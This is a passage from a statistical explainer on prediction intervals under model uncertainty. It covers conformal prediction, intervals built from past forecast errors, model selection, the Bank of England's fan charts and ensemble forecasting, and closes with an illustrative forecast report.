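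Recalibration achieves little when the pool is already close to calibrated. In Gneiting and Ranjan's other example, daily returns on the S&P 500, it made almost no difference. Wu and Griffin pooled 32 models of monthly exchange rates for nine currencies. Most of the pools were nearly calibrated, and none of the six recalibration methods they tested significantly improved the log score for any currency. Some made it worse because the corrections had their own estimation errors. A different way of combining the models gave intervals that were too wide, and recalibration helped. For the Japanese yen, a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalizes misses improved by about 7%.

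A fixed correction also assumes that the pool's faults stay the same. In one of Wu and Griffin's simulations, the pool alternated between too narrow and too wide. These faults largely canceled out over the whole sample, so a fixed correction changed little. Corrections that adapted to recent errors worked much better in that simulation, but they did worse than a fixed correction when the fault was constant. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that the plain pool may be the best choice when past data are scarce.

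### Intervals from the combined forecast's own errors

Another approach is to measure the errors of the combined forecast directly, which avoids having to work out how the models' errors are related. Qu and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from observed errors. For a 95% interval:

1. Choose a possible value for the next outcome and add it to the data as if it had occurred.
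2. Refit every model and recalculate the weights on the extended data.
3. Calculate the absolute error of the combined forecast for every observation, including the added one.
4. Keep the value if more than 5% of these errors, counting its own, are at least as large as its own.
5. Repeat for many possible values. The interval consists of the values kept.

Refitting the models treats the added value exactly like the real observations. Without refitting, the models would fit the old observations better than the new one, and the interval would be too narrow.

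The stronger of the method's two guarantees requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information, as in a random sample of house sales. The fitting procedure must also give the same result whatever the order of the observations. The true outcome's error is then equally likely to have any rank among all the errors, so coverage is at least 95% at any sample size. If ties between errors are impossible, coverage is at most 95% plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of observations, so with 99 observations it lies between 95% and 96%. The guarantee holds even if every model is wrong and the weights come from the same data.

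Time series are rarely exchangeable, so they get a weaker guarantee that coverage approaches 95% as the series gets longer. The process must be stationary, meaning that its distribution doesn't change over time, and a long record must be representative of it. The estimated parameters and weights, or at least the combined fitted values, must also converge. AIC weights may keep fluctuating when several models are equally good, and Qu and colleagues don't establish whether the guarantee holds in that case. Stationarity rules out structural change and random walks, so the guarantee doesn't cover a forecaster who can't tell a random walk from a stationary autoregression.

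Refitting the models and weights for each possible value can be slow. A faster version fits them on the first half of the data and measures the errors on the second half. It also works with Bayesian averaging and bagging.

Qu and colleagues tested their intervals on the US equity premium, the monthly return on the S&P 500 minus the return on Treasury bills. They averaged 20 regressions, each with a different predictor, and made 100 one-month forecasts from moving windows of 212 months. The 95% intervals covered 94% to 96% of outcomes, depending on the weights and the version of the method, and the 90% intervals covered 90% or 91%. With only 100 forecasts, a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the true coverage could still be slightly too low.

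Equal weights gave a mean squared error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0019 or 0.0020 for estimated weights. A random-walk benchmark also had an error of 0.0016, and its 95% intervals had the same average width and coverage as those from equal weights. The method therefore gave reliable intervals even though averaging the 20 models was no more accurate than the benchmark. Estimated weights did better in a second test, on 414 house sales in and around Taipei, where models with more predictors were generally more accurate. Every method's coverage in that test was within one percentage point of the target.

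The basic conformal interval has almost the same width for every forecast. Qu and colleagues also give an adaptive version for time series, which widens the interval when recent errors have been large. Neither version uses the current disagreement between the models, so coverage could be right on average but too low in the months when the models' forecasts are furthest apart.

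## Can intervals be built from past forecast errors instead of from a model?

A forecaster can set the next interval using the errors in a method's past forecasts. The interval's width then doesn't depend on the model's assumptions about its errors, so even a wrong model can have intervals with roughly the right coverage, as long as its future errors resemble its past ones.

### Recording the errors

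In 1971, Williams and Goodman proposed building intervals from past forecast errors. In their rolling-origin test, the forecaster refits the model to all the data so far at each step and records the errors at each horizon. For a 95% interval, the forecaster finds the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the errors at the chosen horizon and adds each one to the new forecast.

Williams and Goodman applied the procedure to monthly numbers of business telephone lines. The errors were closer to a skewed gamma distribution than to a normal one, but this caused no difficulty because the interval limits came from the errors themselves. Gardner wrote in 1988 that the procedure was so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported using it since Williams and Goodman. Ten years later, Chatfield thought it was due for another look because computers had become much faster.

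Past forecast errors include the effects of a wrong model structure, even if the forecaster doesn't know what is wrong. Suppose a model's sales forecasts are 20 units too high on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. About 95% of past errors (actual minus forecast) then lie between −40 and 0, so a forecast of 400 gets an interval of 360 to 400, which corrects for the bias.

The method also measures how errors grow with the horizon instead of calculating that growth from a formula. In the earlier example, the random walk's formula gives an interval of ± 6.20 ten periods ahead. If the series is really the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, the random walk's ten-step errors have a standard deviation of 2.23, and a long record of them would give an interval of ± 4.36.

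Errors from the fitting period are a poor substitute for genuine forecast errors, even when the forecaster measures them at the right horizon, because a ten-step "forecast" inside that period comes from a model that was fitted to data that include the outcome.

Gardner used fitting errors anyway and compensated with the Chebyshev multiplier of 4.47. On the subset of 111 competition series, these 95% intervals covered 95.8% of later values, compared with 79.1% for the usual multiplier. But if the standard deviations had been right and the errors normal, a multiplier of 4.47 would have covered practically every value. Two faults roughly canceled out to give the good result, and Gardner acknowledged that they might not on other data. They did not cancel out for series with fewer than 20 observations, where coverage was 83%.

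The larger multiplier widens an interval of 400 ± 20 to 400 ± 46, and Chatfield thought intervals that wide had little practical use. Granger had suggested publishing 50% intervals instead, which depend less on extreme errors, but Chatfield disliked giving users a range that would miss the actual value half the time.

### Comparison with model-based intervals

In *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) compared the two approaches in simulations with 120 observations. They fitted each model to a moving window of 30 observations, which gave 81 errors at a horizon of ten periods. The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals at that horizon.

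| True process | Model used | Model-based interval | Interval from past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.85 | Autoregression | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.85 | Random walk | 91.6% | 76.3% |
| Autoregression, coefficient 0.85 | Autoregression, forecasts 1 too high | 68.7% | 74.1% |
| ARMA(1,1) | Exponential smoothing | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| Random walk | Autoregression | 67.5% | 71.2% |

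Using past errors reduced the damage from a wrong model but had no advantage when the model was right. Every figure in the last column is below 80%, because 81 overlapping errors are a small sample and a model fitted to 30 observations has imprecise parameters. The mistakes in the table are also easy to make, since the Dickey–Fuller test failed to reject a unit root in about 70% of the series simulated with a true coefficient of 0.85.

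Lee and Scholtes then forecast nine monthly exchange rates, adjusted for inflation, up to ten months ahead. Economists have long disagreed about whether such rates return to a stable level. The coverage of model-based intervals depended heavily on whether the forecaster used an autoregression or a random walk, while the coverage of intervals from past errors barely did. One month ahead, the two approaches differed little. With the autoregression, the 80% model-based intervals covered 76% to 83% of values, depending on the country, and the intervals from past errors covered 76% to 84%.

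Lee and Scholtes proved that, for any forecasting model, coverage approaches the stated level as the record of errors grows, under two main conditions. The process must be stationary, and every forecast must use a window of the same length. Williams and Goodman's growing window breaks the second condition, so the early errors come from less precise estimates than the final forecast uses. A fixed window avoids this, but the final forecast can then use only the latest 30 of 120 observations.

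To meet the first condition, Lee and Scholtes advise differencing a series that isn't stationary. But deciding whether to difference is roughly a choice between an autoregression and a random walk, so the forecaster still has to make part of the model choice that the method was supposed to avoid.

The proof covers any fixed rule for turning a window of data into a forecast, including one that searches for the best model. If the forecaster repeats the search in every window, the past errors will include its effects. The errors will be too small if the forecaster instead picks a model using the whole series before collecting them.

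### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a similar method with an exact guarantee. The forecaster fits a model to one part of the data, then uses it to predict the rest, called the calibration data, and records the absolute errors. Suppose there are nine:

3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 21, 26, 38

An 80% interval extends either side of the forecast by one of the past errors, ranked from smallest to largest. The rank of that error is 0.8 times one more than the number of errors, rounded up if necessary. Here the rank is 8, and the eighth-smallest error is 26. If the model forecasts 400, the interval is 374 to 426.

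If the next error, the tenth, is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, it has an 80% chance of being one of the eight smallest, and so no larger than 26. This argument doesn't require the model to be right or the errors to be normally distributed.

With only nine past errors, a 95% interval would have to be infinitely wide, because it would need a tenth-smallest error. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 errors, and with exactly 19 it extends to the largest of them.

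The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration data the forecaster might have had. With 19 errors, the coverage of a 95% interval falls below 90% if all 19 lie within the range that contains 90% of errors, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 14%.

### Exchangeability and time

The next error is equally likely to have any rank only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Time series rarely meet this condition. Large errors often follow large errors, for example, so after a turbulent month the next error is more likely to rank among the largest.

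Split conformal intervals nevertheless often work well on time series. Barber and Pananjady (2025) explain why in *Predictive inference for time series*. They simulated errors that were each the sum of the current shock and the previous t shocks, so errors more than t periods apart were independent. With n calibration errors, the loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to t/n. An earlier upper bound on the loss, by Oliveira and others, was proportional to the square root of such a ratio. For t = 5 and n = 500, the ratio is 1% and its square root is 10%.

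Their proof measures how much the distribution of the series changes when an earlier observation moves to the end. Moving a single observation would separate it from its neighbors, so they cut the series into two blocks, drop some observations between them and swap the blocks. Most neighbors then stay together, and if dependence fades quickly, the swapped series has nearly the same distribution as the original. The result covers autoregressions and other models that use past values, but the loss is small for this reason only if the process is stationary.

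Even if average coverage is right, the share of values covered in one test period varies by chance, and dependence over time changes how much it varies. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derived the distribution of this share, which helps a forecaster judge whether a shortfall is larger than chance would explain. If dependence fades very slowly, the distribution may not be even approximately normal.

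Other versions adapt the method to time series. Some need a model whose forecasts converge on the best possible ones, and others need to know how the distribution has shifted, which forecasters rarely do. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about the process. After each outcome, the forecaster adjusts the miss rate used to set the next interval:

next rate = current rate + γ × (0.05 − miss)

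Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the rate and so widens the next interval. Adding up the adjustments over T forecasts gives:

share of misses − 0.05 = (first rate − last rate) / (γ × T)

The rate can't go far outside the range 0 to 1, because below 0 the interval is infinitely wide and never misses, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. If γ is 0.05 and the first rate is 5%, between about 1% and 5.4% of the first 500 intervals must miss, even if the process has changed.

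This guarantee concerns the long-run share of misses, not the probability that the next interval will contain its value. Later intervals that are much too wide can offset a run of misses after a sudden change. With γ at 0.05, a single miss lowers the rate used for the next interval from 5% to 0.25%, and that interval needs at least 399 past errors to have a finite width. A smaller γ makes the intervals steadier but weakens the guarantee. With γ at 0.01, the share of misses after 500 forecasts could be anywhere from zero to about 6%, so the intervals could be much too wide throughout.

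### Choosing the model with the shortest interval

The conformal guarantee assumes that the forecaster chose the model before looking at the calibration errors. A forecaster with several models may calculate an interval from each and publish the shortest. But an interval can be short because its model happened to have small errors in the calibration data.

Suppose a forecaster has ten equally good models, each with 19 calibration errors, and the errors are independent across models. Each model's 95% interval extends above and below its forecast by the size of its largest error, and the forecaster picks the model with the narrowest interval. Coverage falls from 95% to 86%, or to 76% with 100 models. In practice, coverage would usually fall by less, because models that forecast the same values make similar errors.

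Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, cite a lower limit on coverage that Yang and Kuchibhotla proved for independent data. When one of ten models is chosen after seeing the data, a 95% interval built from 1,000 calibration errors still contains the outcome at least 90% of the time. With 100 errors, the limit falls to 80%.

Yang and Kuchibhotla suggested two remedies. A forecaster can raise the nominal coverage until the lower limit on coverage reaches 95%, but the intervals are then often extremely wide. Or the forecaster can choose the model on half of the calibration data and set the interval with the other half, which leaves fewer errors for each step. Liang and colleagues avoided splitting the data by treating the choice of model as part of the fitting and correcting for it much as Qu and colleagues did for averaged models.

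Wang and Wang (2026), in *Localized conformal model selection*, let the choice of model vary from case to case. One model may predict best for small houses and another for large ones, so their method gives more weight to calibration errors from cases similar to the new one. Picking the shortest interval for the new case alone would break the symmetry between it and the calibration cases, on which the rank argument depends. They restore the symmetry by making the same choice for every case:

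1. Treat each calibration case in turn as the new one, with the real new case taking its place in the calibration data.
2. The new case's outcome is unknown, so calculate each model's interval twice, once as if its error there were zero and once as if it were infinite. The true interval lies between these two.
3. Keep every model whose shorter interval is no longer than the shortest of the longer ones. The model that the forecaster would pick if the outcome were known must be among them.
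4. Use the kept models' intervals to find the lowest and highest miss rates that might give 90% coverage after the selection.
5. For each miss rate in that range, find the shortest interval for the new case. The final interval combines them all.

If the forecaster knew the new outcome, they could find a miss rate at which the selected intervals covered at least 90% of all cases, including the new one. By symmetry, the new case would have at least a 90% chance of being covered. That miss rate always lies in the range from step 4, so the final interval is at least as likely to cover the new outcome.

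Wang and Wang compared the method with the single model that did best in hindsight. In a simulation where a wave changed frequency halfway, the method's 90% intervals were 18% to 22% shorter when the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.1. When the standard deviation was 0.3, the lengths were about the same. There was little room for improvement in that case, because the best single model's intervals were between 1.03 and 1.11 wide, and even a forecaster who knew the true curve would need a width of 0.99.

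The theorem requires independent observations from one distribution, so it doesn't apply to a forecaster choosing between time-series models. Its guarantee also holds only on average across cases, even though the method chooses a model separately for each case.

### A formula that can survive selection

In some regressions, a forecaster can select a model and still use a simple formula. Leeb (2009), in *Conditional Predictive Inference Post Model Selection*, studied the interval:

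forecast ± 1.96 × √(s² × n / (n + 1 − p))

Here s² is the usual estimate of the error variance, n is the number of observations and p is the number of coefficients in the selected model. The extra factor accounts for errors in the estimated coefficients. The forecaster selects the model with the smallest value under the square root.

Leeb proved that this interval's coverage is probably close to 95% if the number of observations left over after fitting the largest model is large enough relative to the logarithm of the number of candidates. The number of candidates can therefore be enormous. The result also applies to the forecaster's actual data set, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over possible data sets. But the proof assumes that the observations are independent, the outcome and predictors are jointly normal, and the forecaster uses least squares. Leeb reports simulations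 suggesting that normality isn't essential.

In one simulation with 2,000 observations and 1,000 predictors, Leeb chose from more than 10¹⁵ possible models that included or excluded predictors in blocks of 20, using a shortcut search that removed one block at a time. Over 100 repetitions, the selected model's 95% interval had a median coverage of 94.9% when a few groups of predictors mattered most and 94.2% when the effects were spread widely. The lowest coverage in any repetition was 92.4%.

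For the same numbers of observations and models, the theorem guarantees only, with 99% probability, that coverage is within about 47 percentage points of 95%. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the interval works in practice, but they provide little evidence about small samples. Freedman's experiment had just as many possible models, with 50 predictors to include or leave out, but only about 50 observations to spare instead of 1,000, which is too few for Leeb's theorem to guarantee anything.

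### Limits of the error record

Past forecasts at long horizons provide few independent errors. Lee and Scholtes had 81 errors from forecasts made ten periods ahead, but these covered only nine ten-period stretches that didn't overlap. If two such forecasts of a random walk are made one period apart, their errors share nine of their ten shocks, so the second error adds little information. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons of up to ten periods. Chatfield notes that with few errors, the measured spread may shrink at longer horizons, and suggests averaging the spread over neighboring horizons.

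An interval can also have the right coverage on average but not for a particular forecast. If the earlier series is an autoregression, the random walk's interval of ± 4.36 covers 95% of values over a long run of forecasts. It covers 99% when the series is at its mean, but only 48% when the series is 5 above its mean. In that second case the interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4, and the series will probably fall back toward its mean. The random walk's formula gives a wider interval, which covers 85% in the same case.

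*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage can be far below the stated level for cases a user singles out as interesting, such as the products with the highest sales forecasts. In *pintervals*, Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) describe a partial remedy of dividing the cases into groups in advance and setting a separate interval for each group. Each group needs at least 19 errors of its own for a 95% interval. They also cite a proof that no conformal method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual case.

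Past errors can't show the effect of a change that has never happened. In the earlier example of a jump in the mean, intervals based on past errors still covered far too few values when the jump came just after the forecast. Gibbs and Candès's method would widen the interval only after the first miss. For the appliance manufacturer that Chatfield advised, even a perfect record of past errors would not have shown that production was about to stop.

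## What should a forecaster report about the choice of model?

A reader who sees only "400 units, 95% interval 380 to 420" can't tell whether the forecaster tried one model or fifty, or whether another model fitted just as well and gave a different forecast. Forecasters can report this in several ways, from a list of assumptions to a full set of competing forecasts.

### Levels, assumptions and lists

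Chatfield preferred the standard formula because it is simple, and he doubted that better-calibrated methods were always worth the effort. But he recommended publishing 90% or perhaps 80% intervals instead of 95% ones, and stating beside them the assumptions that the future will resemble the past, that the forecaster has identified the right model, and that the errors are roughly normal.

Granger suggested 50% intervals because a lower coverage level gives some protection against extreme errors. Suppose 95% of errors follow the assumed normal distribution, and the other 5% have a standard deviation five times as large. A 95% interval then misses 8% of outcomes instead of 5%, while a 50% interval misses 52% instead of 50%.

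But a lower level doesn't help when the forecaster understates the typical size of the errors, as often happens after model selection. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger than assumed, even a 50% interval covers only 41% of outcomes. An 80% interval is easier to check than a 95% interval, because 20 forecasts should produce about four misses instead of one.

A forecaster can warn readers that the forecast assumes the model is right, but readers can't judge how much that assumption matters without knowing the alternative models. Other disclosures can give them some of that information.

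| What the forecaster publishes | What readers learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | What could make the interval fail | How likely that is, and how large the error would be |
| Every model tried | How much room the search left for luck | Whether the models' forecasts differ |
| Each plausible model's forecast | How much the answer depends on the model | How likely each model is, and which errors they share |
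| Coverage of past intervals | How well the method has worked | Whether the future will resemble that record |

A list of models should also include decisions about the data, such as Chatfield's decision to drop six months of sales in the insurance dispute. A coverage record should include its dates, because the choice of period can change the forecast. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* (Slingo and Palmer, 2011) gives the example of a UK seasonal forecast for the winter of 2009–10. The chance of a cold winter was 20% when forecasters calibrated the system on the previous 40 years, but over 40% when they used only the last ten.

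### The Bank of England's fan charts

A fan chart shows a forecast as bands that widen further into the future. The Bank of England's older charts started from the most likely path for inflation or growth and showed probabilities around it, as the news service MNI describes. Past forecast errors gave a starting point for the width, which the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee could adjust by judgment. The committee could also make the fan lopsided if it thought the risks were greater on one side.

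The Bank made a lopsided fan by joining halves of two normal curves at the most likely value. Suppose that value is 2% inflation, with a standard deviation of 1 point below it and 1.5 points above. The chance of inflation above 2% is then 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%. The median is 2.3% and the mean is 2.4%, so the chart has three central forecasts. A post on LSE Blogs complained that publishing all three, along with a range of probabilities, was too much information.

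*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the inflation fans were relatively well calibrated and the GDP fans less so. Kevin Dowd had earlier found the GDP fans unreliable at short horizons but better at longer ones when he used the latest GDP estimates, according to NIESR's *Recent Developments In Economic Forecasting*. Because the fans mixed past errors with judgment, a poor result didn't show which of the two caused it.

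In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his April 2024 review, he said the fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and attracted little public attention. He recommended eliminating them (City AM, *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*) and making greater use of scenarios. He also wanted the Bank to convey uncertainty more qualitatively (investingLive, *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations*, 2024). The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations.

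Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) said in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would keep its fan charts "for now", but base them on past errors and describe the balance of risks in words. The July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) still had fan charts around its central projection. Their width matched forecast errors from 2004 to mid-2025, and the Bank expected 90 out of 100 outcomes to fall inside them.

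The fan is based on past errors, so it makes some allowance for model uncertainty, but its width doesn't depend on how much plausible models disagree today. The Bank also left out errors from the pandemic. If one year in ten were exceptional, and the fan covered 90% of outcomes in normal years but none in exceptional ones, it would cover 81% overall.

The Bank's scenarios show why inflation might differ from the central projection. In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East made energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, said in *Central reservations* that the only recent precedent was in May 2020, early in the pandemic. In its July report, the Bank again gave a central projection, of 2.6% inflation in the third quarter of 2027, and added two scenarios. Inflation was 2.4% in the milder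 scenario and 4.1% in the adverse one.

The Bank did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. In the adverse scenario, inflation peaked at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027. The Bank warned in July that inflation could exceed this scenario, though it thought this less likely. By November, after energy prices had risen further, it expected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027, according to the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

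The Bank of England has also begun to publish more about its past forecasts. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) examines how they performed and responds to another of Bernanke's recommendations.

### Many models can share one mistake

Some organizations publish forecasts from many sources together. The Bank has collected probability forecasts of inflation and growth from up to 48 outside forecasters, and epidemic forecast hubs collect forecasts from research teams. Readers can see how far the forecasts differ, but they need a record of outcomes to judge whether the combined range is reliable. Such a record showed that the pooled Seattle temperature forecasts were too wide.

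The opposite fault arises when models share errors, because their forecasts can then agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. The table shows how often the outcome falls outside the range of all the models' forecasts, assuming their errors are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance.

| Correlation between models' errors | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | Almost never |
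| 0.5 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 41% |

An interval widened to include every model's forecast may still miss the outcome. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the 11 positions among the ranked forecasts, so it falls outside their range with a probability of 2/11, or 18%. If the correlation is 0.9, even a hundred models often fail to bracket the outcome, because each new model shares most of its error with the others.

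Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, show that even a tiny error in a model's structure can ruin its probabilities. Their example is a pond whose fish population follows a simple rule, with the population measured as a share of the pond's maximum:

next week's population = 4 × this week's × (1 − this week's)

The forecaster doesn't know the exact population today, so they run the model from 1,024 possible starting values, a set of runs called an ensemble, and treat the spread of results as a probability forecast. This works well if the model is exactly right. Bradley and colleagues then supposed that the true rule differed slightly from the model, by at most 0.005 in any one week. Small differences in this model double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 could grow to 0.64 after seven more weeks. At eight weeks, the model's forecast put nearly all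 the probability on the pond being less than half full, when under the true rule it was almost certain to be more than half full.

Bradley and colleagues also simulated a bookmaker who set odds using the model. The bettors followed simple rules, such as backing any outcome with an implied probability between 25% and 50%. Most of them quickly made money, although they knew nothing that the bookmaker didn't. When the researchers repeated the comparison of the two rules with 2,047 other sets of starting values, the model's forecasts were about as bad as before in a third of cases, less bad in another third, and fairly close in the rest. A real forecaster wouldn't know which case applied.

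The example depends on a system in which small errors grow quickly. In the earlier autoregression, by contrast, using a coefficient of 0.79 instead of 0.8 changes the ten-step forecast only from 0.54 to 0.47. The example also uses many runs of one model, not a set of different models. Using different models would help if their mistakes differed, but not if they shared a wrong structure.

Weather forecasting supports a more favorable view of ensembles. Before a severe storm struck England in October 1987, the BBC forecaster Michael Fish had only a single forecast, which showed no sign of it. Slingo and Palmer show a later reconstruction with 50 alternative runs, many of which developed a deep depression. Early ensembles varied only the starting conditions, and their spread was too small. Better choices of starting conditions helped, but the spread matched the forecasts' typical error only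 after forecasters also added random variation to the way models represent small-scale processes such as clouds.

Weather forecasters could make this correction because they see new outcomes every day, but climate scientists can't check forecasts for the 2080s this way. Slingo and Palmer describe the 21 climate models in one international assessment as an "ensemble of opportunity", because nobody designed the set to cover the range of possible outcomes.

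The two sides disagree most clearly about the UK Climate Projections of 2009, which gave probabilities for local changes late in the century. Slingo and Palmer saw these as an advance because users could weigh risks by their probability, but acknowledged that the projections left out some uncertainty about the models' resolution. Bradley and colleagues objected to the precision of results such as a 50% chance that London's rainfall would fall by 20% to 30% by 2080. They conceded that their pond example didn't prove climate models had the same fault, but thought that anyone defending the probabilities should have to show why the models didn't have it. Without a record of outcomes, a forecaster can still publish the models' range, but has much weaker grounds for attaching a probability to it.

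### When is an interval too wide?

Imperfect probabilities can still be useful. Smith (2006), in *Predictability past, predictability present*, doubted that fully reliable probability forecasts were attainable, but described users who could still benefit from ensembles. One is a builder deciding whether to pour concrete that frost would ruin. If waiting costs £1,000 and ruined concrete costs £10,000, the builder should wait whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. Another is an electricity producer who buys gas early when a cold spell is moderately likely, because storing extra gas costs far less than running out.

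Widening an interval to be safe can make such decisions worse. Suppose a shop loses £9 of profit for each item it runs short and £1 for each item left over. It does best by stocking enough to meet demand 90% of the time. If the lost profit is £99 instead, the target is 99%. The table shows how much the shop's expected cost rises when the demand forecast has the right mean but the wrong standard deviation.

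| Lost profit per missing item | Forecast half as spread out as it should be | Forecast twice as spread out as it should be |
|---|---|---|
| £9 | +26% | +47% |
| £99 | +171% | +75% |

Doubling the spread causes a larger loss than halving it under the lower penalty, but understating the spread is much worse under the higher one. A forecaster who serves both kinds of user can't choose one safety margin that suits everyone. Publishing several points of the forecast distribution, such as its 10th, 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, is more useful because it lets users apply their own penalties.

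### A sample report

Suppose the series in the running example is a company's monthly sales in thousands of units, with a mean of 100 and a current value of 105. The company has 60 months of data, and the autoregression and the random walk have nearly equal BIC scores. In the example report below, on sales ten months ahead, the intervals come from the two models, but the test results and the other models are invented.

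| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Models tried | Autoregressions with one and two lags, a random walk and a linear trend. No data dropped. |
| How one was chosen | The one-lag autoregression had the lowest BIC, by only 0.1 points over the random walk. The two-lag version gave almost the same forecast, and the trend fitted much worse. |
| Chosen model | Forecast 100.5, 80% interval 98.4 to 102.7 |
| Plausible alternative | Random walk: forecast 105.0, 80% interval 100.9 to 109.1 |
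| With model uncertainty | 80% interval 99.0 to 107.7, giving the one-lag autoregression and the random walk equal weight |
| Past coverage | In 21 rolling tests that repeated the whole selection, the chosen model's interval contained 12 outcomes and the combined interval 17. The tests span only three separate ten-month periods. |
| Left out | Errors in the estimated mean and coefficient, changes in the market such as the loss of a large customer, and models nobody tried |

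If the random walk is right, the chosen model's interval has a 21% chance of containing the outcome, while the combined interval has a 77% chance. If the autoregression is right, the combined interval has an 83% chance. The 21 tests are too few to confirm any of these figures.

It helps to report each model's forecast as well as the combined one. Suppose the factory can make 103,000 units a month. The chance that demand will exceed its capacity is 7% under the autoregression, 74% under the random walk and 40% when the two are weighted equally. A manager who saw only the 40% wouldn't know that the decision to expand depends almost entirely on whether the recent rise in sales is permanent. The judgment of the company's salespeople may be a better guide to that than either model.
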